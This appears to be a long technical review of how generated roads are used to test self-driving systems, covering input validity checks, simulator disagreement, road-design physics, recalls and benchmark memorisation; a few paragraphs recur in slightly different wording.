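A fixed cut-off for frequency wouldn't solve this either. In a footnote, the EU regulation suggests an overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though makers may use other measures. Suppose the car leaves its lane on one hairpin in 100, and one departure in 100 kills someone. Meeting a hairpin once every 1,000 hours would use up the whole allowance. If the car left its lane on every hairpin, meeting one every 100,000 hours would use it up. How rare a road must be before the maker can ignore it therefore depends on how badly the car drives it, which the maker can learn only by testing.

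The European Commission requires makers to show that the system doesn't increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. If the approval authority counts hairpins as such a scenario, the family living above the hairpin gets some protection. If it doesn't, a declared minimum radius of 25 m still makes the hairpin a fair test, but the declaration doesn't ensure that anyone will run that test.

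## Do validity checks agree with people and road engineers?

A failure on a generated road means little if the road makes no sense, so all four views depend on some kind of validity check. Most of the evidence on how well these checks match human judgement comes from images of digits and everyday objects, and much less comes from roads.

The company adds artificial snow to pictures from South Korea to test whether its software would work in Canada. Some of the images are fine, but others are white-outs in which even an expert couldn't see a fault.

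The tool compares each altered picture with its original on 13 measures, including an autoencoder's error, and a classifier uses these to predict whether the alteration is acceptable. If the classifier is confident enough, the tool keeps its answer. When no confident answers remain, a person labels a few of the leftover pictures, and the tool retrains the classifier and repeats the process. The average accuracy was 97%, at least 12.9% better than two older methods given the same amount of human labelling.

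Testers can't apply this tool directly to roads because it checks whether one picture is a legitimate alteration of another, and a road generated from random control points has no original. The tool also needs a good number of labelled examples to start with. But its loop, in which people judge only the borderline cases, would suit roads well. The measures could be the speed, the tightest radius and the distance at which the bend comes into view.

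The need for some such filter is clear from Mzoughi, Haj yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*. They ran four generators and found that Sinvad caused a failure with every one of its ImageNet tests. Its pictures included completely black ones, so the perfect score was worthless. (They used a simpler picture-generating network inside Sinvad than Riccio and Tonella did, which probably explains why the results were even stranger.)

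Mzoughi and colleagues report that generators that found more failures tended to make less natural pictures. On handwritten digits, though, AdvGAN had both the highest failure rate, 99.1%, and the most natural pictures. They also measured naturalness by closeness to the original picture, so a convincing new picture could score badly. Still, if a car fails on every generated road, the tester should check that the roads are valid before concluding that the car is at fault.

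### Two machine checks and 220 people

Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators in their study of invalid inputs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of an existing picture. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the numbers inside a network that generates pictures. DeepJanus, the tool that bends roads, turns a digit into an outline, moves the outline's control points and redraws the digit.

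Each tool had to produce pictures that a well-trained network misread. The tools each made 100 from handwritten fives, 100 from fives in photographs of house numbers, and 20 of pizza, based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The exception was DeepJanus, which made no pizza pictures because Riccio and Tonella found no good way to outline such complex images. The automated checks were Dola's and SelfOracle, which both use autoencoders trained on the same pictures as the network under test. Riccio and Tonella then recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site. Two people looked at each picture and either chose a category or said it didn't belong to any. If they disagreed about whether a picture was valid, Riccio and Tonella left it out of the comparison.

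On average, the automated checks accepted 84% of the pictures and agreed with people 78% of the time. People accepted 819 of the 914 pictures on which both assessors agreed, or about 90%, so a program that accepted every picture would have agreed with people more often than either check did. The agreement therefore seems weaker than Riccio and Tonella suggest when they call it a good match.

The checks did worst at finding bad pictures, which is what testers want them for. Of the 95 pictures that people rejected, Dola's check caught 40 and SelfOracle caught 29. Most of the ones they caught were house numbers from DeepJanus, where the checks rejected nearly every picture, good or bad. Of the 65 bad pictures outside that group, Dola's check caught 10 and SelfOracle caught none. Dola's check also rejected 216 pictures that people accepted, and SelfOracle rejected 107.

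Three groups of pictures show how the errors arise:

| Share of pictures accepted | Dola's check | SelfOracle | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0% | 1% | 61% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 35% | 35% | 81% |

DeepJanus generates house numbers in black and white because it keeps only the outline of the digit. Real house numbers come in many colours and on many backgrounds. An autoencoder trained on photographs of real house numbers reconstructs a black-and-white digit badly and so rejects it, but a person can often still read the number.

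Sinvad's autoencoder for ImageNet had the opposite problem, accepting pictures in which familiar fragments formed no recognisable object. ImageNet is so varied that an autoencoder trained on it learns many small visual details and can rebuild almost any picture from them. The human figure is unreliable, though, because the two assessors agreed on only 10 of the 20 pictures, accepting 6 of them.

DeepXplore often left faint noise behind its digits. People ignored it, but every handwritten digit in the training set had a perfectly black background, so the checks treated the noise as a large departure from that set. Both checks also accepted all 18 DeepXplore digits that people rejected. Some of DeepXplore's changes made a picture almost completely white or black, and a nearly blank picture may be easy to rebuild.

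In all three cases, the autoencoder compared the picture's small details with the training data, while people looked for a digit or an object. A check on road images might similarly reject an ordinary road because the grass is a different colour, or accept one whose lane lines run off into a field. Riccio and Tonella didn't test this, but they suggest that others could extend the study to steering by deciding how large an error counts as a failure.

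### Valid pictures with a new right answer

A readable picture can still be a bad test if the generator has turned one digit into another, because the tester then counts a correct reading as a failure. Among the house numbers that people considered valid, only 38% on average still showed the original digit. For Sinvad and DeepJanus the figure was 9%. Sinvad, for example, turned a 5 into something that people read as a 1. DLFuzz, which changes pixels very slightly, kept the original label in 99% of its valid handwritten digits, but it can't produce anything very new.

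This complicates the DeepJanus result, because although the automated checks wrongly rejected many readable house numbers, rejecting them would have spared a tester many false failures. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) uses 364 human assessors instead of automated checks, partly because such checks don't test whether an input still matches its label.

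Bending a road doesn't change what the car should do, but other alterations can. If a generator adds a fork, as Yang and colleagues' can, "follow the lane" no longer specifies one path, so the tester also has to specify a route. Otherwise, a tester who expects the car to go left will fail a car that reasonably goes right.

### Asking people only about the hard cases

People can't check every generated input, so one approach is to have them check only the ones that are difficult to judge automatically. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* describes a tool that does this, developed with a company that looks for faults in photographs of power grids. The company adds artificial snow to pictures from South Korea to find out whether its software would work in Canada. Some of the resulting images are usable, but in others the snow hides so much that even an expert couldn't see a fault.

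The tool compares each altered picture with its original on 13 measures, including an autoencoder's error. A classifier uses these measures to decide whether the alteration is acceptable, and the tool keeps the answers that are confident enough. When no confident answers remain, a person labels a few of the leftover pictures, the tool retrains the classifier, and the process repeats. The average accuracy was 97%, at least 12.9% better than two older methods given the same amount of human labelling.

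Testers can't apply this tool directly to roads, because it checks whether one picture is a legitimate alteration of another, and a road generated from random control points has no original. It also needs a good number of labelled examples to start with. But the loop would suit roads well. The measures could be speed, the tightest radius and the distance at which the bend comes into view, and people would judge only the borderline cases.

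The need for some such filter is clear from a result that Mzoughi, Haj yahmed and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*. They ran four generators and found that Sinvad caused a failure with every one of its ImageNet tests. Its pictures included completely black ones, so the perfect score was worthless. (Riccio and Tonella had fitted Sinvad with a more powerful picture-generating network, which probably explains why their results were less extreme.)

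Mzoughi and colleagues also found that generators that caused more failures tended to make less natural pictures. There were exceptions, such as AdvGAN, which had both the highest failure rate (99.1%) and the most natural pictures on handwritten digits. The study measured naturalness by closeness to the original picture, so a realistic picture that differed from the original could score badly. Still, if a generator makes the car fail on every road, testers should check whether the roads are valid before concluding that the car is at fault.

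A tester can also make the generator more cautious. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* studies a setting that pulls each picture's code towards the average:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w is the code, w̄ is the average code and ψ is above 0 and at most 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes. For handwritten digits, two assessors accepted 11 of 25 pictures at that setting and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6. A stronger pull, ψ = 0.5, brought the number back down to 17. The assessors had to say whether each picture was a valid example of its intended digit, so their answers also covered whether the label had survived.

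But variety fell from 0.194 to 0.152 on the study's measure between ψ = 1 and ψ = 0.6. For roads, that loss could remove the very layouts the test is meant to cover. If a generator straightened every bend by multiplying its curvature by 0.6, the hairpin with a 30 m radius would become a bend with a 50 m radius, which is easier to accept as a road but no longer the bend the tester was worried about.

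### What people notice in a simulated car

Most of the human evidence on driving tests concerns the verdict, and little of it concerns the road. Birchler, Kombarabettu Mohammed and colleagues (2023), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, had 50 people watch test drives in BeamNG and CARLA, first on a screen and then through a virtual-reality headset, from outside the car and from the driver's seat. After each warm-up, participants watched one drive without obstacles and one with obstacles, and rated the safety of each from 1 to 5.

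People gave higher ratings to drives in which the car stayed in its lane, so the usual pass-or-fail rule tracks what they consider safe. But when the car left its lane, they felt much less safe if there were obstacles, while the rule counts both drives as the same failure. The rule can also pass plainly bad driving, such as Birchler and colleagues' example of a car that runs a red light in CARLA without leaving its lane.

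Participants also rated the CARLA drives as safer when they could control the car's speed from a keyboard while the software steered (p = 0.013). One participant complained that the BeamNG driver seemed to go too fast in the bends. People apparently consider the car's speed when they judge a bend, which is a good reason not to show assessors only a map of the road.

There is little evidence on whether the roads looked realistic. Birchler and colleagues asked about realism once for each simulator, not for each road, and sorted the comments by subject. Only 14 comments concerned the shape, surface or structure of the road, and 9 of those were favourable. The largest group, 46 comments, was about how things such as the scenery and cars looked. Participants aged 18 to 30 rated the simulations 17% more realistic than older participants did, and most participants came from computer science, so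 another group might have answered differently.

This doesn't settle whether people would accept the hairpin as a road. A better experiment would show drivers one generated road at a time, at a stated speed, and ask whether they could see where the lane goes and would be willing to follow it. Supporters of the first view appeal to a human standard, and the drivers' answers would provide one. Road experiments have mostly used design guidelines and geometry rules instead.

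### Real ingredients in the wrong proportions

Another way to check realism is to compare simulated crashes with real ones. Song and colleagues compared 1,049 collisions from DeepScenario, a public set of computer-generated tests, with 282 collisions that companies reported from tests of automated cars in California. They described each crash by its weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision.

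It was raining in 49% of the simulated crashes but only 5% of the real ones, mainly because DeepScenario divided its tests about equally between sun and rain. About 10% of the simulated crashes involved a pedestrian, compared with one of the 282 real ones. Nine of the real crashes happened on roads with an unusual condition, such as roadworks or deep holes, but none of the simulated ones did. DeepScenario's lead author told Song and colleagues that the simulator couldn't produce many of these conditions.

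Individually, though, the simulated crashes resembled real ones. After removing repeats, Song and colleagues had 24 combinations of the five features, and 17 of them exactly matched real crashes. The other seven were close to real crashes. Whether DeepScenario is realistic enough therefore depends on what the tester wants from it. The proportions matter a lot for estimating risk, but a tester looking for faults may be content with crashes that could happen.

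None of the five features describes the shape of the road, so a rear-end crash on a dry hairpin in daylight would count as identical to one on a straight street in the same conditions. Adding the radius of the bend would separate the two, but the real crashes come only from places where companies chose to test. If no company has driven a mountain road, the hairpin crash will match no real crash, and the comparison can't distinguish an absurd road from one where no company has tested.

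### Maps that join up

Programs that generate whole street networks usually come with measurements of the result, but these don't fully establish that the roads are valid. Li and colleagues scored RoadWeaver on connectivity and alignment. These scores catch real defects, since a gap of several metres between two lanes can leave a car with nowhere to go. They also loaded 100 maps into a simulator and requested 1,000 routes from its route planner. Every map loaded, and 98.7% of the requests produced a route. But a route found by the planner can still include a corner that no car could take at normal speed.

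Two other scores, the share of points that are dead ends and the share that lie on a loop, don't really measure validity. Li and colleagues treat fewer dead ends and more loops as better, which makes sense for a city. But a mountain road that ends at a village would score badly on both, although people drive such roads every day.

RoadWeaver caps how much a street can change direction at each step as it grows, which in effect sets a minimum radius. A cap of 20° for every 10 m, for example, would allow a radius as small as about 29 m. The program then adds a further turn that depends on the style of the network, so the limit isn't strict. More importantly, Li and colleagues don't report comparing the bends with the speed of the traffic, checking signs or how far ahead a driver could see, or asking people to judge the maps. The hairpin could be part of a map with excellent scores and still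 be impossible to drive at the speed a tester chooses.

### The hairpin and the speed

An engineer might first ask whether the tyres can hold the car on the bend. On a flat road, the highest possible speed is

v = √(μgR)

where μ is the friction between tyre and road, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and R is the radius of the car's path. With μ = 0.7, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt, the hairpin allows 14.4 m/s, or about 52 km/h. If rain lowers μ to 0.4, the limit drops to about 39 km/h.

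At these speeds the car is about to slide, and nobody designs a road that way. The guide of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials, which supplied the 47-foot limit in the DeepJanus experiment, uses a similar formula with a much lower allowance for friction:

minimum R = v² / (g(e + f))

Here e is the sideways slope of a banked road and f is the sideways friction that designers may assume. The guide bases f largely on what drivers find comfortable, and lowers it as speed rises. On a flat road, the minimum radius is 47 feet at 15 mph, where f is 0.32, about 99 feet at 20 mph, where f is 0.27, and 300 feet (about 91 m) at 30 mph, where f is 0.20. The hairpin's radius is 98 feet, so its limit is almost exactly 20 mph (32 km/h). The minimum radius at 30 mph is almost the same as the radius of the tightest bend in the system's training.

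Between 32 and 52 km/h the two checks disagree. Suppose the car enters the dry hairpin at 45 km/h and leaves its lane. The tyres had enough grip for the turn, so a tester who uses the friction limit counts this as a failure on a valid road, while a tester who uses the design guide discards the result. Which tester is right depends on whether the system chose that speed or the test imposed it.

A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3.4 m/s² travels about 93 m while slowing from 70 km/h to 32 km/h. The road-generation contests use a flat, empty field, where the driver can see the bend from that distance. If trees hide the bend until the last 50 m, the driver will have barely begun to brake on reaching it, unless a sign warned of it earlier.

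The view round the bend matters as well. With a wall 2 m inside the car's path, the driver can see only about 22 m along the lane, and can stop within that distance only at 23 km/h or less. The same hairpin therefore has several speed limits:

| Condition | Highest speed on the 30 m hairpin |
|---|---|
| Dry road, friction of 0.7 | 52 km/h |
| Wet road, friction of 0.4 | 39 km/h |
| American design guide, no banking | 32 km/h |
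| Wall 2 m inside the car's path | 23 km/h |

At 25 km/h, the speed limit for DAVE-2 in the 2023 contest, the hairpin is within the first three limits but not the last. A car could stay in the middle of its lane all the way round and still be going too fast to stop for a cyclist who has fallen off behind the wall. A driving system that reacts in one second instead of 2.5 could stop in about 14 m, so this limit depends on how quickly the driver or system reacts.

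A road's validity therefore also depends on the speed, the signs and how far a driver can see. A list of (X, Y) points contains none of this information, so if a tester publishes only the points, other people can't tell whether the test was valid.

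## Do failures on generated roads recur on real roads and in other simulators?

A road can pass every validity check and still exist only in a simulator. If the car leaves its lane there, the cause may be the simulator's tyre model, graphics or timing rather than the driving system. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, calls a simulated failure that wouldn't happen in reality a false alarm. The opposite error is false confidence, when the system passes a test it would fail in reality because the simulator makes driving too easy.

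One way to rule out a false alarm on a generated road is to find a real place with the same kind of road and see whether the system fails there too. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* with trajectory predictors, the parts of self-driving cars that forecast where a vehicle will go next.

### Bending recorded streets

Bahari and colleagues tested three learned predictors, LaneGCN, WIMP and DATF. Each receives two seconds of a vehicle's movement and a map of the lanes around it, and forecasts the next three seconds. All three were trained on Argoverse, a public dataset that covers 290 km of lanes in Pittsburgh and Miami. On the original streets, they hardly ever predicted a path that left the road, and errors in the dataset's maps explained more than 90% of the cases where they did.

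Instead of scattering control points, Bahari and colleagues took these recorded streets and bent the part ahead of the vehicle. If x is the distance along the direction of travel, each point on the map moves sideways:

new point = (x, y + f(x − b))

They set b to 5 m and made f zero for negative values, so the road up to that point stays as it was. They used three versions of f, and the examples below use the values from their illustrations:

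- For a single turn, f(x) = 0.002x³ over the first 10 m, after which the road runs straight on. It ends up at about 31° to its old direction.
- For a double turn, the program subtracts a second copy of the same turn, starting 10 m later. The road bends one way and then back, and continues parallel to its old line but 6 m to one side.
- For a ripple, f(x) = 6(1 − cos(2π × 0.017x)). The road swings 12 m to one side and back again every 59 m.

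Many of the recorded vehicles were going too fast for such bends. The program therefore finds the tightest radius on the new road, calculates the highest speed at which the tyres would grip, and lowers the vehicle's approach speed to that limit if necessary. The tightest part of the single turn above has a radius of about 12.7 m, which allows about 34 km/h on dry asphalt.

The program then searches for the worst case. For each street and each predictor it tries 60 changed versions and keeps the one that puts the largest share of the predicted points off the road. This table gives the share of scenes in which at least one predicted point was off the road:

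| Predictor | Original street | Single turn | Double turn | Ripple | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| DATF | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| Rule-based controller | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column describes the worst of many attempts on each street, so it doesn't mean that LaneGCN fails on 66% of bends. The measure is also strict, since a single predicted point off the road counts as a failure. LaneGCN put 23% of all its predicted points off the road. But failure is almost impossible in some scenes, such as those with a stationary vehicle. Without them, LaneGCN's failure rate rises to 81% and DATF's to 99%.

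The rule-based controller follows the middle of the lane using a simple model of how a car steers. Its perfect record is good evidence that the changed roads were passable. Bahari and colleagues also looked separately at the vehicles that had been going too fast for the new bends. Without the slowing step, the controller's off-road rate for these vehicles rose from 1% to 3% and LaneGCN's from 85% to 92%, so excessive speed explains little of LaneGCN's failures.

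The single turn would still violate the American design guide's minimum radius, which is 14.3 m at 15 mph. Moving points only sideways also narrows the lanes wherever the road runs at an angle. A 3.5 m lane shrinks to 3.0 m at 31°, so a prediction can fall outside it slightly more easily.

Different predictors often failed on the same scenes. Of the scenes that made LaneGCN fail, 61% also made WIMP fail and 82% made DATF fail. Bahari and colleagues suspect a shared cause. In most training examples, a vehicle's past movement is nearly enough to forecast its path, so a predictor can do well while hardly using the map. But past movement doesn't reveal a bend that starts just ahead of the vehicle. They didn't test this hypothesis.

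### Searching the map for similar places

To find out whether such roads exist, Bahari and colleagues downloaded maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. They cut 20,000 random 200 m by 200 m squares from each. The part of LaneGCN that reads maps converted each square and a generated road into lists of 128 numbers. A search program then picked the ten squares whose numbers were closest to those of the generated road, and LaneGCN made predictions on those squares.

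The LaneGCN predictor also predicted off-road paths on real roads in all four locations, including a street in New York. At least some of its failures on the generated bent roads therefore have counterparts on real streets.

The search doesn't show how common such places are. Bahari and colleagues published examples, including some where LaneGCN stayed on the road, but they gave no failure rate for the retrieved places or for the cities as a whole. If LaneGCN failed in only one square per location, that would be 4 squares out of 80,000, but the true number could be in the thousands.

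A failure rate for randomly chosen squares would also have provided a comparison. LaneGCN was trained only on Pittsburgh and Miami, and on a different kind of map, so it might do badly in Paris for reasons unrelated to sharp bends. If it failed as often on random Paris streets as on the retrieved ones, resemblance to the generated roads would not explain the failures.

The similarity measure is also a problem, because it comes from LaneGCN's own map reader. Two streets can have nearly the same 128 numbers and look quite different to a road engineer, and Bahari and colleagues claim only that the real places partially resemble the generated ones. The measure is useful for finding more failures, since a network will probably respond similarly to streets with similar numbers. A measure independent of LaneGCN would be better for judging whether a generated road is realistic. For example, a tester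 could list every bend with a radius under 15 m in the 80,000 squares, which would also show how rare such bends are.

The generated roads were also useful for training. Bahari and colleagues trained LaneGCN for ten more passes on a mixture of the original streets and the bent ones. On the sharpest bends, its off-road rate fell from 66% to 46% and its share of stray points from 23% to 14%. On the gentlest bends, where there was little room for improvement, the off-road rate fell from 8% to 7%.

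On the original streets, LaneGCN's forecasts were wrong by 1.35 m on average and by 2.98 m at the end of the three seconds, both before and after the extra training. The usual benchmark therefore gave both versions the same score, although the retrained one left the bent roads much less often. The retrained version still failed on nearly half of the sharpest bends, and the gain is for the same three kinds of bend used in the extra training. Bahari and colleagues don't give a figure for the real places.

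### Predicting a path and driving it

The 66% is a rate of wrong forecasts by a trajectory predictor, which doesn't steer the car. The rate of dangerous driving could be much lower. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that the car in front will leave the road, the self-driving car may brake unnecessarily or plan badly around that car, but it may also correct the forecast a moment later.

Experiments on a full-size car show that this connection can be weak. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) disturbed the camera images and laser scans of a Volkswagen Passat in 72 ways, including artificial snow, glare and blur. They did this first on recorded data and then on the live sensors while the car drove itself along a public street with a 30 km/h limit. One of the two driving systems tested was a steering network modelled on DAVE-2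 and trained on 150 drives.

Some disturbances that looked mild on the recordings made the car leave its lane or collide, while others badly degraded the outputs on recorded data but had little visible effect on the driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues changed the sensor input, not the shape of the road, so their results don't show how a car would handle the bent streets. The results do give a reason to expect that the predictor and the car would often fail on different roads.

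### One driver in three simulators

Most road generators test a driver that steers, but usually in a single simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) checked how many of the resulting failures recur in a different simulator. They used BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, and gave all three the same asphalt road, green grass and sunny weather. Udacity and Donkey have simpler physics than BeamNG and treat the car as a rigid body.

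The study tested three lane-keeping networks: DAVE-2, a vision transformer (a more recent design for processing images) and TCP, which combines the camera image with a planned path. Each was trained on drives from all three simulators, so unfamiliar graphics can't be the main reason for a disagreement between simulators. Before the experiment, the networks drove 16 easier roads ten times in every simulator without failing.

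A search program then looked for roads on which the car strayed more than 2.2 m from the middle of its lane. Sorokin and colleagues sorted the failing roads by number of turns and sharpest curvature, took three from each group, and drove each one five times in every simulator that the search hadn't used. They repeated the drives because even a single simulator can give different verdicts on the same road. A failure counted as confirmed only if the car failed every time. (They call such failures "valid", but the word here concerns agreement between simulators, not whether the road makes sense.)

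On average, 47% of the failures that the search found in one simulator also occurred in both of the others. For TCP, the share was below 25% whichever simulator the search used.

Sorokin and colleagues then built MultiSim, which searches for failures by driving every road in two simulators and favouring roads where the car does about equally badly in both. Of the failures it found, 70% recurred in the third simulator. The figure was 65% for an older method, which searches in two simulators separately and then runs the roads from each in the other. Comparing these figures with the 47% for single-simulator failures makes both methods look slightly better than they are, because their failures had to recur in only one new simulator rather than two.

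The rates also vary widely around these averages. When MultiSim searched in BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures for DAVE-2 and 98% for the vision transformer recurred in Udacity, but only about 25% did for TCP. When it searched in BeamNG and Udacity, 55% of the failures for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP recurred in Donkey.

The 99% figure may be less impressive than it looks. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car in Udacity couldn't steer as sharply as the other two. Such a car will also fail on most sharp bends where another car failed, whatever caused the original failure. A tester who uses a second simulator as a check should therefore know how often the car fails there on roads it passed in the first.

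Some disagreements were quirks of one simulator. In BeamNG, but not in Udacity or Donkey, the car often moved into the left lane after a sharp curve near the end of the road, perhaps because the road was about to stop. Trying to fix the steering network in response would probably have been wasted effort.

Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether two simulators would disagree. In the DAVE-2 run they illustrate, the predicted disagreements lay mostly between the kinds of road the car passed and the kinds it failed. DeepJanus looks for failures in that region, so its results are safer evidence that a limit exists than of exactly where it lies. For example, if the car passes on a 34 m bend and fails on a 30 m one in BeamNG, the change might come at 26 m or 38 m in another simulator.

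Failures well beyond the limit should be more likely to recur, but the roads that cause them are also more likely to be invalid. Sorokin and colleagues give the example of a 70 m two-lane road whose sharpest bend has a curvature of 0.24. Networks such as DAVE-2 have to follow this road, and the tested network left its lane in BeamNG and Donkey but not in Udacity. If the curvature is in inverse metres, the bend's radius is about 4 m, which is tighter than most real cars can turn. A road that no car could follow would cause failures in every simulator, so agreement between simulators can't replace a validity check.

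### The same roads with a different driver

Ali found much more disagreement in a much larger comparison, reported in *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Milano-Bicocca. The comparison used the 32,580 roads in SensoDat, a public collection. Their pass and fail labels came from BeamNG.AI, the driver that knows the whole road's shape in advance. Ali wrote a converter, OpenCat, to turn the OpenDRIVE files into the splines Udacity uses, then had DAVE-2 drive every road in Udacity.

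| | BeamNG.AI in BeamNG | DAVE-2 in Udacity |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 19,926 (61%) | 32,035 (98%) |
| Failed | 12,654 (39%) | 545 (2%) |

At most 4.3% of BeamNG.AI's original failures recurred with DAVE-2, even if all 545 of DAVE-2's failures were on roads where BeamNG.AI had also failed. The converted roads matched the originals almost perfectly, so a change in their shape can't explain the low recurrence. DAVE-2 passed every road in one set of 964, of which BeamNG.AI had passed about 53%.

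The experiment can't show that most of the BeamNG failures were false alarms, because Ali changed the driver and the simulator together, and possibly the definition of failure too. DAVE-2 failed when it was more than 3 m from the middle of the lane, while SensoDat's documentation doesn't give an exact threshold. Ali argues that a different threshold could explain only a small part of the gap. This is plausible, and it would be easy to check by rescoring the recorded drives at 2 m and 2.5 m. A difference in speed might explain more of the gap.

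Ali suggests that Udacity's simple physics makes the car easier to control, but Sorokin and colleagues found that Udacity's car couldn't steer as sharply. Both could be true if most of SensoDat's bends are gentle enough for that car. Sorokin and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about simulators because each network stayed the same when the simulator changed. Running both drivers on the same roads in both simulators, with the same speed limit and threshold, would separate the driver's effect from the simulator's.

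Ali's result is still a strong reason for caution about reusing test labels. A "fail" label in SensoDat means that BeamNG.AI failed on that road in BeamNG, so a team testing another system can't assume the road will be hard for theirs. Ranking tools trained on such labels may be learning the weaknesses of one driving system.

### From a simulator to a physical car

Simulators can agree with each other and still differ from reality, since they may all leave out the same thing. BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey all showed the networks a clean road on a flat field in good weather. Risk Estimation Fidelity, the check described earlier, compares simulated and real failure rates, but a tester needs to compare results on individual roads to find out whether the hairpin failure also happens on a real one.

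*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared failures in pure simulation, in tests that link a physical vehicle to a simulation, in mixed reality and in real driving. Mixed reality, which combines real and simulated surroundings, reproduced real failures best. Differences in what the system perceived mattered more than differences in how the vehicle responded to its commands. For the hairpin, this suggests that a tester should check the appearance of the simulated grass, kerbs and lane markings at least as carefully as the behaviour of the tyres.

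*Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of driving tests in CARLA, pairs each unfamiliar route with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic. Any difference in the result must therefore come from the change to the scene, so a pair can show that the change caused a failure in the simulator, which a single failing road can't. The paper doesn't argue that its results transfer directly to real roads.

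For a single road such as the hairpin, an engineer could check on a test track whether the failure also happens with a real car. Track tests would be too slow for thousands of generated roads but practical for the few failures that occur in every simulator and that an engineer accepts as valid.

### Road layout in recalls and investigations

American recall and investigation records from 2025 and 2026 also provide evidence from cars already in service. Very few of the cases list the road layout as part of the problem. The clearest of these involve temporary layouts at roadworks, and none lists an unusual bend as a cause.

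NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo robotaxis that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It describes 13 such entries. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. Waymo reported that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

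By 29 June Waymo had updated all affected cars to recognise construction zones better and slow down when they might be in one. In November, three robotaxis nonetheless entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways from 11 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then issued another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from these events.

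Most road generators couldn't have found this fault, because the freeway itself was ordinary and cones and signs had changed which parts of it were open. A car that drove down the middle of a closed lane would get a perfect score on the usual lane-keeping measure. To find the fault, a generator would have to add closures to its roads, and the test would have to count entering one as a failure.

In its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, NHTSA noted that several incidents had happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and that the problem might be repeatable. Something about the junction may have contributed to the failures, but the agency defined the alleged defect by the system's response to signals, signs and lane markings, not by the road's shape. Other recalls concern different hazards, such as stopped school buses in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)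 and heavy smoke in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

The small number of cases is weak evidence that unusual layouts are safe. Robotaxis that stay in cities and on freeways will encounter few mountain hairpins. The recall form also has entries for the defect, its cause and the remedy, but none for road geometry. A car running wide on a tight bend might appear in the report only as a lane departure. To count such cases, an investigator would need every incident's location and would have to measure the bends on a map.

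## Does a failure show a flaw in the system or a gap in its training data?

A driving system can score well on familiar roads partly by memorizing them, yet such a score is the usual evidence that it has learned to drive. If the system then leaves its lane on a road unlike any in its training, the builder can call the failure expected, but only by assuming that the system has learned to drive and just lacks examples of that kind of road.

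### Driving down a remembered street

NAVSIMv1 is a widely used benchmark for planners, the programs that choose a car's path. It consists of recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The planner receives one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds. Its score, out of 100, is roughly

score = (no collision at fault) × (stays on the road) × (average of safe spacing, progress and comfort)

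so a plan that leaves the road scores zero.

The benchmark keeps its test scenes out of the training data, but Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They made a new split that reserved whole neighbourhoods for testing, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. They then trained one copy of each of four planners on the original split and another on the geographic split.

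Poh and colleagues ran both copies on the same 7,941 scenes, none of which either copy had trained on. The original copy's training data might have included another drive past the same spot, but the geographic copy's did not. Scoring each copy on its own test set would be misleading because the two sets contain different scenes. Scored that way, even a planner with no sensors gains 2.3 points from the geographic division, though it can't recognise a place.

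| Planner | Original copy | Geographic copy | Points lost | Lost where a training drive had passed | Lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and laser scanner) | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The last two columns are the best evidence for memory. Nearly all the loss from the geographic division is at places where one of the original copy's training drives had passed within 5 m in the same direction. Elsewhere the original copies are no better. (The Latent TransFuser's gain of 2.8 points disappears if about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore are left out.) If the geographic division simply produced worse planners, they would do worse everywhere. Ego-MLP, whose only input is the car's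 own motion, shows no clear difference between the two kinds of place.

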